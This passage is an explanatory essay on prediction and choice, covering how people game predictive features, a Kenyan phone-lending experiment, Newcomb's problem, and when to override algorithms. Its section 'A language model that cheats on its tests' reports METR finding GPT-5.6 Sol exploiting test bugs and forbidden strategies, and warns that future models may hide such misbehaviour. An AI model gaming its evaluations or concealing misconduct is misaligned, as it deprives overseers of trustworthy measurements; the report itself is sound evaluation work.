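| The school's policy | Weight w | Error from ignoring real differences | Error from unequal gaming | Total error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
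| Keep the old weight | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignore books | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Re-estimate until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

So a feature that predicted perfectly becomes worthless at its old weight as soon as the school rewards it. The feature still contains information, and the school can recover some of it by re-estimating the weight each year. If families gamed a weight of w, the best weight for the resulting data is 1/(1 + w²). Starting from 1, the weight goes to 0.5, then 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settles at 0.68.

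The best weight is lower, because lowering the weight also makes families buy fewer books. But the school has to keep to it. Once families have responded to a weight of 0.59, the school could predict that year's pupils better by using 0.74, which would reduce the error from 0.29 to 0.26. If families then expected 0.74 the next year, the error would rise to 0.37. Gamba and Hennessy's *Manipulable Data, Goodhart’s Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* reports that the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik reached the same conclusion in an earlier model, where a decision-maker who can commit to a weight always does best with a lower one.

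Repeatedly refitting a predictor may never produce a stable formula. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues chose to show how standard methods can fail, a formula refitted each round to the latest data alternated between high and low weights on the easily faked feature. When refitted to all past data, it approached a stable formula only after more than a thousand rounds.

If every family could game the predictor equally easily, the second term of the error variance would be zero. The school could keep w = 1, lower its intercept and predict every pupil's results perfectly. Families would still waste money on books, because any family that stopped buying them while the others continued would get a worse prediction for its child.

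Gaming can even help if the people who find it easiest also have the highest V, because buying books is then itself a sign of a promising pupil. With a correlation of 0.5 between c and z, the best weight is still about 0.61, but the error variance falls to 0.15. The school would need evidence of that correlation before relying on it.

### Correcting for gaming or encouraging it

In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the statistician can undo the effects of gaming completely because everyone faces the same known cost. In the school example that isn't possible, because two pupils with the same x may have different mixtures of z and gaming.

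Hennessy and Goodhart also point out that a statistician who cares only about accuracy will choose larger weights than would be best for society, because that statistician ignores what other people spend on gaming. In the school example, families spend an average of 1.5 units when w = 1 and 0.52 when w = 0.59. Averaging different formulas can reduce this spending. Suppose two features predict equally well and are equally easy to fake, and one formula uses only the first while another uses only the second, each with a weight of 1. Spending on each feature is proportional to the square of its weight, so averaging the formulas, which gives each feature a weight of 0.5, halves total spending compared with using either formula alone.

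Gamba and Hennessy study borrowers who want a lower interest rate and can inflate a figure that a lender uses to predict repayment. They find that giving the figure more weight can be best when each borrower must either inflate it by a fixed amount or leave it alone. Accuracy suffers when some borrowers inflate the figure and others don't, and more weight may persuade nearly everyone to inflate it.

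Suppose borrowers can inflate the figure by exactly 1, at a cost spread evenly between 0 and 1.1 and independent of V. The true figure again equals V, with a variance of 1. At a weight of 1, inflating the figure raises the prediction by 1, so 91 per cent of borrowers do it, and the error variance is 0.08. At a weight of 1.1, everyone does it, the lender lowers its intercept to offset the inflation, and the error variance falls to 0.01. If costs ran up to 3 instead, getting everyone to inflate the figure would take far too high a weight, and the best weight would be about 0.8.

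If a lender adopted the steeper weight, honest borrowers who refused to inflate the figure would get predictions about 1.1 too low. Gamba and Hennessy use theory and numerical examples, and leave tests on real data to future work. When borrowers in their model can choose how much to inflate the figure, committing in advance gives almost the same weights as repeated re-estimation. The gap between 0.59 and 0.68 in the school example is larger, probably because their calculations for that case used the same cost of gaming for all borrowers.

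### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

Some lenders in Kenya set credit limits by analysing how applicants use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues built an app that imitated these services and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app predicted income, intelligence and overall phone activity, and paid people according to the prediction.

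In some weeks of the experiment, participants had no reason to change their behaviour, which provided the clean data. In others, the app paid randomly chosen participants to do more of one thing, such as sending texts, which showed how easily people could change each behaviour. Finally, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, if it classified them as, for example, high earners. It randomly assigned participants to a standard formula or one designed to account for gaming, and either kept the formula secret or showed it to them with a calculator.

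The second formula applied the reasoning behind the lower weight in the school example to several features. Texts were much easier to change than calls, so to predict income, the formula cut the weight on outgoing texts by 73 per cent and on outgoing calls by only 13 per cent. The table shows the typical error in dollars (the square root of the average squared error) for all three predictions together. The average payment was about $3.

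| | Standard formula | Formula allowing for gaming |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for gaming | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Reward, formula secret | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Reward, formula disclosed | 4.93 | 4.31 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23 per cent. Switching from the secret standard formula to the disclosed robust one would raise error by only 8 per cent. This matters for regulation because companies often argue that they must keep their formulas secret to keep them accurate.

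The evidence for the size of this benefit is fairly weak. The figures for the disclosed formulas come from 252 and 216 weekly results, and those for income alone come from 91 and 74. The income formula explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income even before any gaming. For income, the standard formula's error was $3.55 when people were not rewarded and $3.24 when they were rewarded but the formula was secret. Gaming probably didn't improve the predictions, so this 31-cent drop is more likely to reflect chance differences between the groups. The drop is larger than the 21 cents by which the robust formula beat the standard one when both were disclosed.

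The experiment is stronger evidence that people respond to rewards for particular behaviours. Participants who were paid to send more texts, for example, sent many more. Those who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction, though these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

### A language model that cheats on its tests

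An AI system can also game a measure of its own ability. In June, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The tests are software tasks, and METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested in the same setup.

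| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range its tasks can measure |

Scoring the cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have done those tasks honestly, which is probably too harsh for at least some of them. Scoring the attempts as successes assumes that it could have done all the tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

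METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of the best existing systems on software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

These estimates also depend on METR finding the cheating. METR warns that if future models show much less misbehaviour, they may have learned to hide it, so a fall in detected gaming doesn't necessarily mean that a measure has become more reliable. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate from one test may not apply to another.

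### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to use features that are hard to fake. Suppose the school also has a supervised reading test that nobody can game, whose score is z plus independent noise with a variance of 1. In the old records the test adds nothing, because the number of books already predicts results perfectly. Once families start gaming, the best formula gives books a weight of 0.5 and the test a weight of 0.25, which lowers the error variance from 0.29 to 0.19. The school should therefore keep features that are hard to fake, even if they looked redundant in the old records.

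A feature is even better if the easiest way to improve it is to improve V. When families prepare for a reading test by reading, the pupil gets better at reading, which doesn't happen when they buy books and leave them unread.

To find out what is costly to fake, a decision-maker can pay people to try, as in the Kenya experiment. Asking experts is cheaper. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 177 people, including researchers and online workers. Their estimates of the costs had a correlation of 0.75 with the experimental ones but were generally too low.

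**Lowering the weights** requires no new data, but it makes the predictor less accurate if nobody games it. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulation, the standard formula had an average squared error of 0.27 without gaming and 3,961 with it. The robust formula had an error of 9.2 without gaming and 1.9 with it. When the robust formula was built as if gaming were twice as hard as it was and features were not linked, its error with gaming rose to 10.8, still far below the standard formula's.

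Lowering a feature's weight also works only if it makes gaming less rewarding. If the school gives places to the forty pupils with the highest predictions and bases those predictions only on the number of books, halving the weight doesn't change the pupils' ranking, so families have as much reason to buy books as before. The school would have to move weight to another feature or make the places less valuable.

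**Audits** can make gaming less attractive even if the decision-maker checks only a few cases. If the school inspects one family in ten and the penalty is 5 for each unit of gaming it finds, the expected penalty is 0.5 per unit, so the gain from each unit falls from w to w − 0.5. The best weight is then about 0.78, with an error variance of 0.10. The inspectors must be able to tell unread books from a family's ordinary collection, or they will also penalize honest families. A random audit that also measures V shows how predictions compare with true values after people have started gaming.

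Enforcement can also teach people how to avoid it. Björkegren and colleagues mention a study of a ban on selling an endangered fish in Chile, where stricter enforcement could help vendors learn the inspectors' methods and evade them better.

**Secrecy** appears to have helped in Kenya, where the standard formula did better when participants couldn't see it. But Hardt and colleagues argue that it isn't a robust defence, because formulas leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who estimate an unpublished rule from what they can observe about others. Laws may also require disclosure. The European Union's data protection rules, for example, give people a right to meaningful information about how automated decisions work.

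A partial leak can be worse than full disclosure. Suppose every family has c = 3 and the school uses a weight of 1. If nobody knows the formula or everybody does, the school can predict perfectly with the right intercept. If half the families know it, those families raise their figures by 3, the others do nothing, and the error variance is 2.25. The predictions are worse than if the school ignored books. A decision-maker who wants to keep a formula secret should still choose one that would work tolerably well if people discovered it.

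Randomization makes the reward for gaming uncertain, but randomizing the formula can lose more accuracy than it saves. Suppose the school tosses a coin after families have bought their books, and gives books a weight of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Families respond to the average weight of 0.5. The error variance is 0.25 after heads and 1 after tails, an average of 0.63. A fixed weight of 0.5 would produce the same gaming and an error variance of 0.31. Björkegren and colleagues also object that a random formula keeps people from knowing how they will be judged. Randomization is more useful for choosing whom to audit.

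### Unequal costs of gaming and fairness

In the school example, rich and poor pupils are equally able on average, but rich families find it easier to buy books. When the weight is 1, the school's predictions are, on average, one standard deviation too high for rich pupils and one too low for poor pupils. A poor pupil has to be two standard deviations better than a rich one to get the same prediction.

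Reducing the weight to 0.59, which minimizes the total error, narrows this gap to 1.2 standard deviations, but poor pupils are still at a large disadvantage. A school that cares about the gap as well as accuracy should choose an even lower weight, or rely more on features that rich and poor families find equally hard to fake. Publishing the formula helps families who didn't know it, but doesn't give them the money to act on it.

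If the school knew how easily each family could game the predictor, it could subtract the right amount from each prediction and remove the bias. In practice it might use a separate intercept for each group, but the law may forbid this for some groups, and people within a group also differ. In Kenya, participants who reported advanced technical skills found gaming only about 10 per cent easier than the others, but across all participants, those at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th. A correction based on reported skills would have missed most of that difference.

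## Choosing when the predictor has forecast your choice

In the school example, families changed the data behind a forecast. A different problem arises when the predictor forecasts the decision-maker's own choice and uses that forecast to set her payoffs before she chooses.

The standard case is Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and Nozick first discussed it in print in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A chooser faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. The predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that one, and has left it empty if it forecast that she would take both. She knows its forecasts are usually right. Nozick found that people divided almost evenly over what she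 should do, and that many thought the other half were being silly.

### Two accuracies and two theories

Let a be the chance of a correct forecast for people who take one box, and b the same chance for people who take both. Evidential decision theory tells the chooser to pick the act with the highest expected payoff, given that she performs it. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) credits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with the framework behind this, in which the chance of each state of the world can depend on the act. The expected payoffs are

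one box: 1,000,000 × a

both boxes: 1,000,000 × (1 − b) + 1,000

so taking one box is better when

a + b − 1 > 0.001

The left side is the difference between a one-boxer's chance of finding the million and a two-boxer's. This difference is also Youden's J, which measures how well a grader tells right answers from wrong ones. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (Cavalcanti, 2009) uses the same two chances to represent how good the predictor is. For other prizes, the threshold is the smaller prize divided by the larger.

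Under causal decision theory, the chooser counts only what her act brings about, and her act can't change whether the million is already in the box. If p is her probability that it is there, taking one box has an expected payoff of $1,000,000 × p, and taking both has an expected payoff $1,000 higher. This holds for every value of p, so the theory's advice is to take both boxes, whatever a and b are.

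Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that if a and b are equal, the evidential threshold is an accuracy of only 50.05 per cent. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right 60 per cent of the time. Neal doubts this. At that accuracy, one box is worth $600,000 by the evidential calculation, and both are worth $401,000.

One-boxers who face a good predictor end up richer than two-boxers. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who favours taking both boxes, accepts that almost all one-boxers leave with $1 million, while most two-boxers leave with $1,000. He still thinks the one-boxers choose irrationally, because each could have had another $1,000.

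### Why overall accuracy misleads

A predictor's overall accuracy depends on a, b and the share of people who take one box. The table gives four predictors.

| Predictor | Share who take one box | a | b | Overall accuracy | a + b − 1 | Evidential advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts one box | 99% | 1 | 0 | 99% | 0 | Both |
| Always forecasts both | 10% | 0 | 1 | 90% | 0 | Both |
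| Equally good on both groups | Any | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.8 | One |
| Forecasts both too often | 90% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 35% | 0.1 | One |

The first predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, but it would have filled the box whatever the chooser did. Taking one box therefore yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,001,000, so evidential and causal decision theory both recommend taking both. The last predictor is wrong about most people, but those who take one box find the million 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for those who take both. On the evidential calculation, that difference is worth $100,000, far more than the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes.

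The second predictor comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's first reaction to the problem, which Neal quotes. Stalnaker thought it obvious that nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be right 90 per cent of the time by forecasting that choice for everyone. He later realized he was wrong about how people choose, but if he had been right, the theories would not have conflicted.

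### Which probability the story supplies

In Nozick's story, the forecast is almost certainly correct, but Nozick gives no separate figures for the two choices. Levi objected to this in *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975). According to Neal, Levi read the story as giving only the overall chance of a correct forecast. If far more people make one choice than the other, a high overall figure leaves a or b open, and the problem has no determinate answer.

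Neal replies that it is natural to require high accuracy for both groups, because this measures the predictor's skill whatever the size of each group. That is a reasonable way to complete the puzzle, but someone who faces a real predictor and has only its overall record still has to find out how the people who took both boxes fared.

A record can also give the chance of each choice given what is in the box, when the evidential rule needs the chance of each content given the choice. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) set up the problem with the first kind of chance in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. In their version the box is full half the time, so the two chances are equal.

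The share of forecasts that come true can differ greatly from the share of choices that were correctly forecast when one forecast is rare. Suppose 90 per cent of forecasts of each kind come true, and the predictor forecasts one box for 99,990 people and both for 10. Of the 99,990, 89,991 take one box and 9,999 take both. Of the 10, nine take both boxes and one takes only one. The share of people taking one box whose choice was correctly forecast, a, is therefore 89,991 out of 89,992, but the same share for people taking both, b, is only 9 out of 10,008. Then a + b − 1 is about 0.0009, just below the threshold, so the evidential advice is to take both boxes.

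*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) argues that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. One-boxers assume that the predictor fixes the chance of each forecast given each choice, while two-boxers assume that the chooser can fix her chance of each choice independently of the forecast. These assumptions can't both be true, because a perfect predictor is impossible if the chooser takes both boxes three-quarters of the time whatever the forecast. The paper concludes that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox, since the assumptions conflict at almost any level of accuracy.

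But accuracy still matters to the evidential chooser, who should take both boxes if a + b − 1 is zero. The causal argument requires only that the choice doesn't affect what is in the box. As Neal points out, the choice and the forecast don't have to be statistically independent. Two-boxers can therefore accept that the predictor is skilful and still take both boxes.

### Whether a record of other people applies

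Nozick's chooser knows that the predictor has often been right about other people, "many of whom are similar to" her. But she might know something about herself that makes that record a poor guide to her own case. The next table uses the groups from one of Neal's examples, with a predictor that looks only at a person's group.

| | Group 1 (80% of people) | Group 2 (20% of people) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
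| Share who take one box | 5% | 55% | 15% |
| Forecast | Both | One box | Depends on the group |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| a + b − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |

If someone doesn't know her group, taking one box is evidence that she belongs to group 2 and that the box is full. If she knows her group and the forecasting rule, she can work out what is in the box, and her choice gives her no further evidence. Under both theories, she should then take both boxes.

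Neal finds a flaw in a published story about a game show. A philosophy student knows that the oracle asked her only whether she studies philosophy, and that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can deduce that the opaque box is empty. The oracle's 99 per cent accuracy therefore gives her no reason to leave the $1,000.

Knowing her group helps a chooser much less if she doesn't know how its members choose. Neal considers two groups of equal size and a predictor that is right 70 per cent of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. A chooser who knows her group, but has no idea how common one-boxing is in either, should treat her own choice as evidence about people like her. She should still expect the forecast to have exactly a 70 per cent chance of being right. If the groups make up 80 and 20 per cent of people, the chance is 72 per cent for someone in the larger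 group and 63 per cent for someone in the smaller.

In a 1992 experiment that Neal describes, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 participants that a computer program had forecast their choices from their earlier answers. One box held 20 points and the other held 250 or nothing. They also told participants that 92 per cent of those who took one box had found the 250 points, compared with 17 per cent of those who took both. These figures give a = 0.92 and b = 0.83, so a + b − 1 is 0.75, far above the threshold of 20/250, or 0.08. About two-thirds of participants took one box.

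The program didn't exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have correctly forecast about 70 per cent of each group's choices. They picked the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse on other people.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed suspects that the participants thought the program detected their first inclinations. If so, a participant who noticed her own first inclination already had the evidence that the forecast depended on. Her final choice gave her no further evidence about the forecast, so under evidential decision theory she should take both boxes. Neal accepts this reasoning but sees little reason to think that participants believed this about the program.

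A nearly perfect record leaves less room for exceptions. If the predictor is wrong about 10 per cent of people, careful reasoners could make up that entire 10 per cent. If it is wrong about one person in 10,000, and careful reasoners are 1 per cent of the record, it was wrong about at most 1 per cent of them. Even that record is inconclusive, because if nearly all the careful reasoners took both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts both for such people would do just as well.

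Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate each chooser's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the chooser can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice determines whether the predictor fills the box. If she is equally likely to be either, taking one box brings the original an expected gain of $500,000 at an expected cost of $500. Causal decision theory then also recommends taking one box, provided that a simulated chooser would care about the original's money. Apart from this argument, it seems to matter little whether the predictor is infallible or just highly accurate. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that treating an infallible predictor as a special case is irrational and reflects a known cognitive illusion.

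### When the accuracy is uncertain

A chooser may doubt whether the predictor can tell people apart at all. Let q be her credence that it discriminates, with a = b = 0.9, and suppose she thinks that it otherwise always forecasts one box. If r is the smaller prize divided by the larger, the expected payoffs, as fractions of the larger prize, are

one box: 1 − 0.1q

both boxes: 1 − 0.9q + r

and one box is better when 0.8q > r. At the standard stakes, q has to exceed only 0.00125, or one chance in 800.

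| Smaller prize ÷ larger prize | Accuracy needed if a = b is known | Credence q needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.05% | 0.00125 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 0.0125 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 95% | No credence is enough |

The credences in the last column would be the same if the alternative were a predictor that always forecasts both boxes. If the evidential chooser's own choice doesn't change q, her decision depends only on the average of a + b − 1 over the possibilities, and a + b − 1 is zero for any constant forecast. The causal chooser takes both boxes at every credence.

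A run of correct forecasts can lower q and so weaken the case for taking one box. Suppose the smaller prize is half the larger and the chooser starts with q = 0.7, so she intends to take one box. She then hears that the last ten people all took one box and found the money. A predictor that always forecasts one box was certain to produce that record, but one with a = 0.9 had only a 35 per cent chance of doing so. Her credence q that the predictor is discriminating therefore falls to 0.45, and she should now take both boxes.

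At the standard stakes, it would take 72 such people to change her mind, but a single person who took both boxes and found the opaque one empty would rule out the constant forecast.

### How a chooser can exploit the predictor

Neal restricts Newcomb's problem to a single round, so that nobody has a reason to influence later forecasts. If the game is repeated, a chooser who learns how the predictor works may be able to profit from its bias.

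Suppose the predictor forecasts whatever she has done more often so far. She can take one box in slightly more than half the rounds and both boxes in the rest. The predictor then always forecasts one box, so she gets the million every time and an extra $1,000 in nearly half the rounds. She averages only about $500 a round more than if she always took one box. If the smaller prize were half the larger, the plan would raise her average winnings by 25 per cent. The plan is acceptable under causal decision theory because her choices now cause later forecasts.

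But she has to know the predictor's rule. If the predictor repeats her last choice, alternating earns her $1,001,000 in one round and nothing in the next, an average of $500,500. Taking one box every time would earn almost twice as much.

Randomizing can have a similar effect in a single round. Suppose the predictor can tell how likely the chooser is to take one box, but can't foresee the result of a random draw. If she uses a random device that gives her a 51 per cent chance of taking one box, the predictor forecasts one box and her expected payoff is $1,000,490.

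The plan is hard to keep to. Neal describes a population in which half the people take one box with a probability of 0.8 and the other half with a probability of 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two halves apart is right 80 per cent of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. But if someone knows she has settled on 0.8, she also knows that the predictor has forecast one box. On both theories, she should then take both boxes, whatever the device shows. If the predictor could foresee that she would ignore the device, it would have left the box empty. The plan therefore works only if she can bind herself to do what the device shows.

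Under Nozick's rules, the predictor also leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomize. Neal thinks this is arbitrary, since people commonly randomize in games. He mentions an alternative rule from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, under which someone who will take one box with probability t gets the million with probability t. The best choice is then t = 1 under evidential theory and t = 0 under causal theory, so the two theories still disagree.

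### How a predictor can exploit the chooser

In Newcomb's problem, someone who follows causal decision theory gets less than he might have, but he never pays to take part. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which he does. A seller offers him two boxes for $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both think her prediction has a 75 per cent chance of being right, whatever he does.

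A box that he buys has a 25 per cent chance of holding $3, so it is worth 75 cents and he should expect to lose 25 cents. A buyer who follows evidential decision theory refuses both boxes.

A causal buyer reasons from his beliefs about what is already in the boxes. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 holds money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a 50 per cent or greater chance of holding money. He values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. Once he has paid, he can treat his choice as evidence of what the seller predicted, and he then expects to have lost money.

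Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit on Monday to refusing both boxes. He knows he will buy one on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by declining the cancellation and buying neither box.

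### Replies to the money-extraction argument

The seller needs only a slight advantage over chance, which weakens a causal theorist's objection that nobody can predict a buyer well enough. If she is right 55 per cent of the time about which box he buys, she can put $2.10 in the box she predicts he won't buy. He then values the better box at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys contains 94.5 cents on average. People are often at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61 per cent more often than it had lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

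The buyer could toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't foresee the result, the buyer has an even chance of getting the $3 and gains 50 cents on average. However, ordinary causal theory never requires the coin, because it never ranks tossing above buying the better-looking box. The seller can also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing then loses money, so the buyer goes back to choosing predictably.

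Some causal theorists also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the chooser knows that she will make it. This doesn't help a buyer who can't choose by flipping a coin, because none of his options is ratifiable. If he knows that he will buy one box, the other looks better. If he knows that he will buy neither, both boxes probably hold $3 and he would rather buy one.

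That last point gives the causal theorist a partial answer. An evidential theorist declines to buy either of two boxes, each priced at $1 and each with at least a 75 per cent chance of holding $3. He will agree that buying one would probably have made him richer, just as a one-boxer can agree that taking both boxes would have earned another $1,000. The single-round case therefore repeats the original dispute about what counts as a loss. The version with the cancellation fee is harder for the causal theorist to explain away, because he ends up 20 cents poorer whatever the boxes hold.

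Causal theorists can reply that choosers often have good reason to want different things at different times. Before the predictor examines her in Newcomb's problem, a causal chooser would pay to commit to taking one box, but afterwards she takes both. If both boxes are transparent, an evidential chooser would likewise pay before looking to commit to one box, but takes both once she has looked. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept these cases but point out that something happens in between in each of them, such as the examination or the look inside, while nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

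A causal theorist could also choose a whole plan at the start and follow it. Refusing both offers is a better plan than paying the fee, so a theorist who does this avoids the certain loss. Planning ahead doesn't help with the original sale, which involves only one decision.

The most promising repair has the buyer consider several sets of probabilities instead of one, including one under which box 1 is probably empty and one under which box 2 is. He judges each option by its worst case. He then refuses to buy, yet still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where doing so adds $1,000 in every case. The drawback is that he also refuses some bets that an ordinary maximizer of expected value would accept. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider their case a devastating counterexample to causal theory in its usual form, but with this repair a buyer can avoid the loss without becoming a one-boxer.

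Evidential choosers are open to a different trick, because their threshold for q is so low. Suppose the operator of a Newcomb game never fills the opaque box, but has persuaded a chooser that there is a one in 500 chance that he discriminates with a = b = 0.9. She calculates that taking only the opaque box is worth $1,800 and taking both is worth $1,200, so she takes the empty box and the operator keeps the $1,000 that a causal chooser would have taken. The gamble would be good by evidential standards if her credence were well founded, so the operator profits only by misleading her. If one earlier player told her that he had taken only the opaque box and found it empty, her credence would fall to about one in 5,000 and she would take both.

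## Deciding when to override the predictor

A doctor, judge or engineer who receives a prediction usually has a forecast of her own, and may override the predictor when she thinks she knows better. Knowing that the predictor makes mistakes is not enough reason to override it, because she may make more. If it is wrong 15 per cent of the time and she would be wrong 25 per cent of the time, then in yes-or-no cases where they disagree, the predictor is right more often than she is.

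### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists have studied this choice for most of a century. Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish a formal method, which calculates a probability from an equation, graph or actuarial table, from an informal one, in which a clinician reaches a conclusion in his head. In the earliest comparison they knew of, psychiatrists were slightly better than a simple tally of favourable factors at predicting which prisoners would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting which would fail. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided.

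The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies comparing formulas with human judgment in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and found that the formulas did better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) summarizes a later review of 136 studies of health and behaviour, in which formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout generalize the finding into a rule that formulas are at least as reliable as human experts when both use the same evidence.

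Meehl's "broken leg" case shows why the condition about evidence matters. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should drop the prediction. The formula ignores broken legs because they are so rare that its records contained none, but we don't need records to see that this injury will keep him at home. Most reasons people give for overriding a formula are less well established and less decisive than a broken leg.

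### A rule for two outcomes

Suppose a program inspects turbine gearboxes and passes some as fit for another year. Of those it passes, 15 per cent break down within the year. An engineer sometimes hears grinding from a gearbox that has passed. The grinding occurs in 40 per cent of the gearboxes that later break down and 10 per cent of those that don't. Should she replace a gearbox that grinds?

If a needless replacement costs as much as a breakdown, she should override the program only when it is more likely wrong than right, given the noise. Let w be the program's error rate, u the share of its errors that have the warning sign, and t the share of its correct predictions that have it. Then

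chance of error given the sign = wu / (wu + (1 − w)t)

which here is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.085), or 41 per cent. The pass should stand. Out of 1,000 passed gearboxes, 60 are noisy and will fail, while 85 are noisy and will last. Replacing all 145 would raise the number of mistakes from 150 to 175.

The noise nearly triples the chance of a breakdown, but that isn't enough to justify overriding a predictor that is usually right. Overriding it requires a likelihood ratio u/t greater than (1 − w)/w, which is about 5.7 here, and the noise has a ratio of only 4. A vague feeling that something is wrong has a ratio of 1 if it comes as often with good gearboxes as with bad ones, so it leaves the chance of error at 15 per cent.

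A cracked casing might be the engineer's "broken leg", a rare fact that justifies overriding the program. Suppose it occurs in 1 in 100 of the gearboxes that fail and 1 in 10,000 of those that last. When she sees a cracked casing, there is then a 95 per cent chance that the program is wrong, and she should replace the gearbox. But because cracked casings are rare, replacing every gearbox that has one would remove less than 1 per cent of the program's mistakes.

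Knowing where the program's errors are concentrated can change whether to override it. Suppose a quarter of the gearboxes have an older design, and 30 per cent of those break down, compared with 10 per cent of the newer ones. If noise is equally informative for both designs, a noisy older gearbox has a 63 per cent chance of failing and a noisy newer one has a 31 per cent chance. Replacing only the noisy older ones reduces the number of mistakes from 150 to about 138. A measured systematic error therefore helps the engineer decide when to override the program, but she needs the error rate for the kind of case in front of her.

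The rule, like reversing a predictor's answers, works only when there are two possible outcomes. If the program had chosen among five repairs, the engineer would have to compare directly how likely its choice and her own favourite were to be right.

### Unequal costs

If a breakdown costs k times as much as a needless replacement, the engineer should replace a gearbox whenever its chance of failing exceeds 1/(1 + k). Of the quiet gearboxes that have passed, 10.5 per cent fail.

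| Cost of a breakdown ÷ cost of a needless replacement | Replace if the chance of failure exceeds | Noisy gearbox (41%) | Quiet gearbox (10.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | 33% | Replace | Keep |
| 5 | 17% | Replace | Keep |
| 10 | 9% | Replace | Replace |

The noise affects the decision only when the cost ratio is between about 1.4 and 8.5. Above that range, the engineer should replace every gearbox the program passes. The program then needs a stricter pass mark, which would fix the problem better than thousands of separate overrides.

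Unequal costs also make overrides hard to judge afterwards. At a ratio of 2, replacing every noisy gearbox is the right policy, even though most of the replacements turn out unnecessary. Someone who counted only mistakes would conclude the engineer had poor judgment.

### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates these two reasons for disagreement using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and the law lets them consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. An algorithm scores that risk and recommends release or detention. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

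A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if she ranks defendants perfectly by risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. They also had to account for detained defendants, because nobody can observe what those defendants would have done if released. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and the most lenient judges released nearly everyone below a given score. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from how those judges' defendants behaved to estimate what would happen if everyone below that score were released.

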